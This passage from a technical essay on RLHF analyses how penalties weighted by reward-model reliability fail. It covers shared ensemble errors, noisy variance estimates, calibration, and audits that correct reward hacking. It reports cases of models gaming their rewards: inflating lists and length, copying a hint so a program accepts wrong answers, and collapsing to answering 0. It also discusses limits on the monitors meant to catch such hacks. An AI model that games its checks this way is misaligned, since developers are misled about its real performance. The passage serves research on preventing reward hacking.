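The projection removed most of the tax in every row, usually with little change in average safety. These averages are a better guide than the paper's headline figure, an "average gain" that rises from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama with both training stages. That figure averages relative changes, so it gives great weight to SimpleQA, a factual quiz on which Llama started at 1.9%. The difference between final scores of 0.3% and 3.3% on this test accounts for more than the whole increase.

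The protection depends on the chosen data. In a DPO run on Qwen, a reference set about helpfulness alone left the SimpleQA score at 1.9%, while adding a separate set about truthfulness raised it to 3.4%, about where it had started. The protected directions also change during training, and computing them only once left the score at 1.5%. Supervised training took 1 hour 49 minutes without the projection, 2 hours 56 minutes with it, and over 4 hours when general data was mixed in instead.

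The projection reduces the alignment tax, but it can cause forgone gain. It removes any overlap with the general gradients, including overlap that would have improved both general ability and safety. With both training stages, Llama scored 59.4 on the WildChat safety benchmark under ordinary training and 45.8 with the projection, although its score on a stereotype benchmark rose from 72.6 to 88.1. If the safety data were right about the WildChat requests, the projection prevented a real improvement on them, because it removes the overlapping part of the update whether or not that part is correct.

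## When the reliability estimate is itself wrong

A penalty weighted by the proxy's accuracy helps only if the developer's estimate of that accuracy is right. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods for language models, advises raising the KL penalty where the reward model is uncertain and lowering it where the reward model is confident. The main objection is that this replaces the assumption of equal accuracy everywhere with an estimate that training can exploit. Optimisation moves the model furthest toward responses with high scores and a light penalty, including any that the reward model confidently overrates.

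Suppose several reward models give the tutor's flattering answer similar scores and the clear one different scores. A developer who takes similar scores as a sign of reliability gives the clear answer a weight of 10 and the flattering one a weight of 1. At $\beta=0.5$, the repaired weighted penalty then lets flattery rise from 5% to 27% and clarity only to 6%, for an average true reward of −0.21. The average was 0 with the uniform penalty and 0.21 with the same two weights assigned correctly.

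### The cost of wrong weights

The risk-budget calculation puts a number on such mistakes. Let $v_i$ be the true error variance in direction $i$, and $\hat v_i$ the developer's estimate. The developer moves by $m_i/\hat v_i$ in each direction. At the same true risk, this earns the fraction

$$\frac{\sum_i m_i^2/\hat v_i}{\sqrt{\left(\sum_i m_i^2\,v_i/\hat v_i^2\right)\left(\sum_i m_i^2/v_i\right)}}$$

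of the best possible gain. With equal slopes and true variances of 1 and 100, the results are:

| Estimated variances | Share of the best gain |
|---|---|
| 1 and 100 (correct) | 1.00 |
| equal | 0.20 |
| 100 and 1 (swapped) | 0.10 |

For the same true risk, correct weights give five times the gain of equal weights, and swapped weights give half. This comparison understates the danger of swapped weights, because a developer with swapped estimates doesn't know the true risk. A move planned to have a standard deviation of 1 would really have one of about 10. The uniform move has the same risk whichever direction is the less accurate one, so the developer can plan for it.

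A fairer comparison includes the developer's doubt in the risk. If the developer is right with probability $p$ about which direction is reliable, the supposedly reliable direction has an average variance of $p+100(1-p)$, and the other has $100p+(1-p)$. Dividing each slope by the average variance in its direction gives the best move. The table gives the expected gain for a standard deviation of 1.

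| Chance of being right | Equal weights | Estimate fully trusted | Weights allowing for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 90% | 0.20 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| 99% | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

So a developer who trusts the estimate completely needs to be right about 75% of the time to match equal weights. Even a developer who is 90% sure that the estimate is right should treat the doubtful direction as about 8 times as noisy, not 100 times.

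### When equal weights are the safest choice

At 50%, the best weights are equal. More generally, equal weights are the *minimax* choice when the developer knows how large the error variances are but not which direction has which, the errors are independent, and the expected slopes are all equal. Under these assumptions, fixing the total expected gain fixes the sum of the shifts $\delta_i$. Averaged over every way of assigning the variances to the directions, the variance of the gain is $\bar v\sum_i\delta_i^2$, where $\bar v$ is the mean error variance. This average is smallest when the shifts are equal. Equal shifts also give the same variance under every assignment, so their worst case equals their average. Any other move's worst case is at least as bad as its own average, so no move with the same expected gain has a better worst case than equal shifts.

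When the slopes are unequal, the argument works if the developer knows only that no variance exceeds some limit $V$. The worst case is then $V\sum_i\delta_i^2$, and the move that minimises it for a given gain is proportional to the slopes, which is the move an L2 penalty produces.

This is a valid defence of the uniform penalty only if the developer knows nothing about where the errors lie. A developer who scores arithmetic with a program and style with a learned network already has some information about that. The minimax choice can also be poor in absolute terms. In the example above, it achieves only a fifth of the possible gain.

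### Errors that every reward model shares

Most estimates of reliability come from disagreement between reward models. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show exactly what disagreement misses. Write the error of model $j$ as $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $J$ models and the $u_j$ are independent. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{mean error})=\mathrm{Var}(c)+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J},\qquad \text{expected disagreement}=\frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

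Disagreement between models does not reflect errors they all share. Suppose five models share an error with variance 1 about flattery and also have individual errors with variance 0.1, while about clarity they have only individual errors, with variance 1. The variance of their mean score is about five times as large for flattery (1.02 against 0.20), but the models disagree ten times as much about clarity. If the two slopes are equal, weighting each direction inversely to the disagreement achieves 44% of the best possible gain, compared with 74% for equal weights.

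Adding more models of the same kind would not reveal an error they all share. If the true quality of some responses were higher by $h$ and every model's error on them were lower by $h$, all the scores would be the same. Afrin and Shihab conclude that scores alone cannot identify a common error, so the developer needs outside evidence or further assumptions. Disagreement between models can also be zero in a flat direction, where the proxy has no curvature of its own, and a penalty proportional to disagreement then disappears.

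*Helping or Herding?* tested how much diversity helps, using five T5 language models trained from scratch at each of three sizes. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, which also changed the sample of pretraining text. Each was fine-tuned five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. These reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. The largest averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

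The researchers built ensembles of five from these models. In best-of-$n$ sampling on the same summaries, a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to the starting model's in 90% of cases when the members had different pretraining seeds. The figure was 87.3% when they shared one, and 85.3% for a single reward model. Diversity therefore helped, but reinforcement learning still exploited features that every member rewarded, even in the ensembles with different pretraining seeds:

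- Lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the dialogue data, but about half of the trained model's answers.
- Summaries trained for quality doubled in length, and the text they shared with the original post doubled too.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency got shorter and dropped numbers.

The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that training moves the model into regions where all the members extrapolate in the same wrong way. They used the ensembles to compute the reward, not to weight a penalty. A penalty weighted by disagreement would probably have been small for the lists, since the members agreed about them.

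Using separately developed models as judges doesn't remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models from seven families classify 1,000 sentence pairs, each of which 100 people had already labelled. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. Nine such judges are worth about

$$\frac{9}{1+8\times0.39}\approx2.2$$

independent ones, and no number of them would be worth more than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same label, they were right 91% of the time. Unanimity is good evidence, then, but a penalty that vanished whenever the judges agreed would treat a 9% error rate as zero.

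Afrin and Shihab estimate that four reward models are worth about 1.5 independent ones. But they measured errors against another learned model, and they prove that noise in such a reference model is indistinguishable from an error the reward models share, so the true figure could be higher.

Training can also produce agreement on wrong answers. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned from the combined verdicts of several evaluators. Its accuracy on school mathematics first improved and then fell while the combined reward kept rising, because the model had found faulty reasoning that most evaluators accepted. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which the reward was agreement among the model's own answers. After 846 steps of training on science questions, the model answered 0 to every question, even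 when its reasoning contained the correct result. A disagreement-weighted penalty creates a weaker incentive of the same kind, because it penalizes responses less when the reward models agree on them.

### Noise in small ensembles

A few models give a poor estimate of variance even when they share no errors. The relative error is $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, where $K$ is the number of models, which gives the 71% that Hahami and colleagues report for five models. With ten models, the number in the GPT-2 experiment of *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the error is still 47%, and reducing it to 10% takes 201 models. That paper proves that weighting never raises the chance of ending up worse than the reference, but the proof assumes that the developer knows the variances.

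Dividing by noisy estimates causes a selection effect. The model moves furthest in the directions whose variance happens to look too small. Suppose every direction is in truth equally reliable and the models' errors are independent and normally distributed. With many directions, inverse-variance weights then keep a share of about

$$\sqrt{\frac{K-5}{K-3}}$$

of the gain that equal weights would earn. This is 94% for twenty models and 85% for ten. For five models it is zero, because a few directions with tiny estimated variances eventually dominate the whole move. The decline is slow, and with a thousand directions the typical share is still a little over half.

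### Calibrated on average, uninformative in detail

A reward model is *calibrated* if, among the comparisons where it gives one response a 70% chance of being preferred, people prefer that response 70% of the time. Hahami and colleagues argue that the usual preference training harms calibration by recording a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label, though they do not measure the effect. The harm depends on how developers collect the labels. If each label is one person's choice, the 51% and 99% cases produce different mixtures of labels, and the usual loss still favours accurate probabilities. If developers keep only the majority's choice, the labels no longer distinguish the two cases.

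Measurements on fixed datasets are fairly reassuring. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, none of which was consistently best. For the two base models whose results it shows in detail, predicted probabilities differed from the observed ones by less than 0.1 on average, and errors in the confidence bounds were below 0.01. The figure for the bounds is weaker evidence because it counts only bounds that are too narrow, so a model that always gave a range from 0 to 1 would score perfectly.

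Good calibration also doesn't show where the errors are. A model that gives every comparison a 70% chance and is right on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which ones it gets wrong. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) trained one model on a full set of human comparisons and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could measure the errors of ensembles trained on a subset. The ensembles' average predictions on the human data were well calibrated, but the rank correlation between error and disagreement among ensemble members was at most 0.36 in this test. Using disagreement to choose new comparisons for people to label worked no better than choosing them at random. All the members started from the same pretrained model, which Gleave and Irving suspect made them too similar.

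Reinforcement learning adds a difficulty because it changes the responses that the reward model has to judge. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves reinforcement learning out of its tests. Pan and colleagues set the width of their reward ranges on held-out data before training. For 90% coverage with 999 held-out responses, they would compute how wide a range each response needs and use the 900th smallest width. This guarantees 90% coverage for new responses of the same kind. However, they reuse the widths as the language model changes, without estimating how its responses have shifted, so 90% coverage is not guaranteed later in training.

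### Program-checked rewards have blind spots too

Lightening a penalty can be risky even in a domain where a program checks the answers, which would seem the safest place to do it. Code can pass every supplied test and still fail on inputs the tests leave out. Moya and colleagues also cite tasks that ask for a general rule behind some labelled examples. Models trained on such tasks often just list each example's label, and a program that checks only those examples accepts the list.

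Their result on control is that no method using only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without fewer correct responses. Two related results concern detection. Any alarm based on that record goes off equally often whether or not hacks exist. Even if a monitor is designed on the correct assumption that hacks exist, for any accepted response there is some possible pattern of correctness under which it mislabels that response at least half the time. Repeating the check does not help, because a deterministic program gives the same result every time. A reliability estimate based on agreement between repeated checks would therefore set the variance to zero and remove the penalty.

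A uniform penalty offers some protection here, but at a high price. Let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the share of the reference model's responses that the program accepts, and let $H$ be the probability of a hack. If training follows the exact gradient from the reference model, Moya and colleagues prove that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\le\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{\beta}\qquad\text{and}\qquad |H-H_{\text{ref}}|\le\sqrt{\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{2}} .$$

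Suppose the program accepts 60% of the reference model's responses and half of those are hacks. To guarantee that hacks rise by no more than 10 percentage points, the developer needs a divergence of at most 0.02, which requires a $\beta$ of at least 20. At that strength, the optimal policy raises acceptance only from 60% to about 61%. At $\beta=0.01$, the bound is above 100%, so it gives no guarantee. The bound also applies only to the size of the change, so hacking could rise or fall.

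Moya and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about penalties on the slope of the reward, which favour regions where the reward changes slowly. If the program accepts everything, the slope is zero and the penalty has no effect, however many responses are wrong. Earlier work linking flat regions to accurate rewards assumed, among other things, that the true reward changes smoothly. In a simple simulated task, hacks still became more common under the slope penalty. A penalty that restores the reference model's relative probabilities of two accepted responses can even do harm, because if training has already shifted probability from a hack to a correct response, the penalty shifts some of it back.

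### Hedging the weights

One way to reduce these problems is to add a small uniform penalty to the weighted one, which means adding a constant to every estimated variance. This works well against noise. With five models, many equally reliable directions and a constant equal to the true variance, the share of the gain rises from near zero to 96%. The uniform penalty also restores some curvature in flat directions. In the earlier example of muddled working, a penalty of 0.1 limited the drift to 0.10.

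The constant does little about a confident mistake. With true variances of 1 and 100, the shares of the best gain are:

| Constant added | Correct estimates | Swapped estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.11 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| very large | 0.20 | 0.20 |

A small constant does almost no harm when the reliability estimates are right, but it does not help when they are swapped. A constant large enough to help with swapped estimates removes most of the benefit of weighting.

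Two studies have tested related methods that combine a uniform penalty with a changed reward or update, but neither added a uniform floor to a variance-weighted penalty. *Helping or Herding?* found that ensembles with different pretraining seeds reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than single reward models did, so the ensemble and the penalty complemented each other. SignCert-PO, the method from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still needed some uniform penalty.

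Another option is to shrink the weights toward equality, which follows from the calculation that includes the developer's doubt. Afrin and Shihab tested a version of this by using five judges' scores to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. They combined the scores in six ways, one of which used weights from a covariance matrix shrunk toward a simpler one. The chosen answer was correct on 10.8% of problems with those weights, 10.0% with a plain average and 7.5% with the best single judge. None of the methods was distinguishable from the plain average.

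Kohli tried other weighting schemes on the nine judges, with similar results. Even when Kohli used the correct labels to set the weights, the schemes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

These results are discouraging but not conclusive. The model that wrote Afrin and Shihab's answers was right only 3% of the time, so their test could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Both studies also weighted judges, which cannot remove an error that all the judges share, whereas a penalty can still restrain the model in the direction of that error if the developer learns about it from another source.

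### Auditing the supposedly reliable directions

A developer can get that outside information by auditing a sample of responses from each domain where the penalty is light, using either people or a slower, more thorough check. If $n$ audited responses contain no errors, the error rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For 300 responses, that bound is about 1%.

A formal guarantee about error variance needs far more data. Afrin and Shihab derived one that uses pairs of answers to the same problem and two independent measures of quality. With 80 pairs, the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the typical variance they were trying to bound was 0.017. They estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

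Moya and colleagues have tested audits inside training. Their method does not set penalty weights. It changes the update directly. Let $g$ be the gradient of the acceptance probability, and $h$ the gradient of the probability of the hacks that audits have found. They add the correction

$$u=-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\|g\|^2}\,g\right)$$

to the ordinary update $g$. The part in brackets is $h$ with its component along $g$ removed, so the correction does not change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or a hack, so whatever the correction takes from hacks it gives to correct responses.

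For example, let $g=(1,0)$ and $h=(0.5,0.4)$, and suppose the audits have found every hack. Without correction, hacks and correct responses both increase at a rate of 0.5. With $\lambda=4$, hacks decrease at a rate of 0.14 and correct responses increase at 1.14. If the developer subtracted $4h$ without removing the component along $g$, hacks would decrease faster, at 1.14, but correct responses would increase at only 0.14.

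In the language-model test, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, and the program checked only the last two digits of the answer. Each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong, so copying the hint was a hack that passed the check with a wrong answer. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers trained the model on a mix of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% answers the program would reject. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the program accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the researchers audited every accepted response during training, and 95.2% when they audited a random quarter.

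That is strong evidence that audits can correct a bad proxy without giving up progress, but the task was easy to audit. Copying the hint was the intended shortcut, so the audited hacks were a good guide to the rest. Hacks in ordinary training can take many forms, and a correction based on one form may not reduce another. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses is also a lot of work if people have to do it, since a run with a million accepted responses would need 250,000 audits.

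A single audit before training would take less work, but its result can become outdated. In the ordinary GRPO run, hacks went from about half of the accepted training examples to 98% of the accepted test responses, even though the program stayed the same. A developer who lightens a penalty based on an audit therefore has to keep auditing the current model's responses and restore the penalty if errors become more common.
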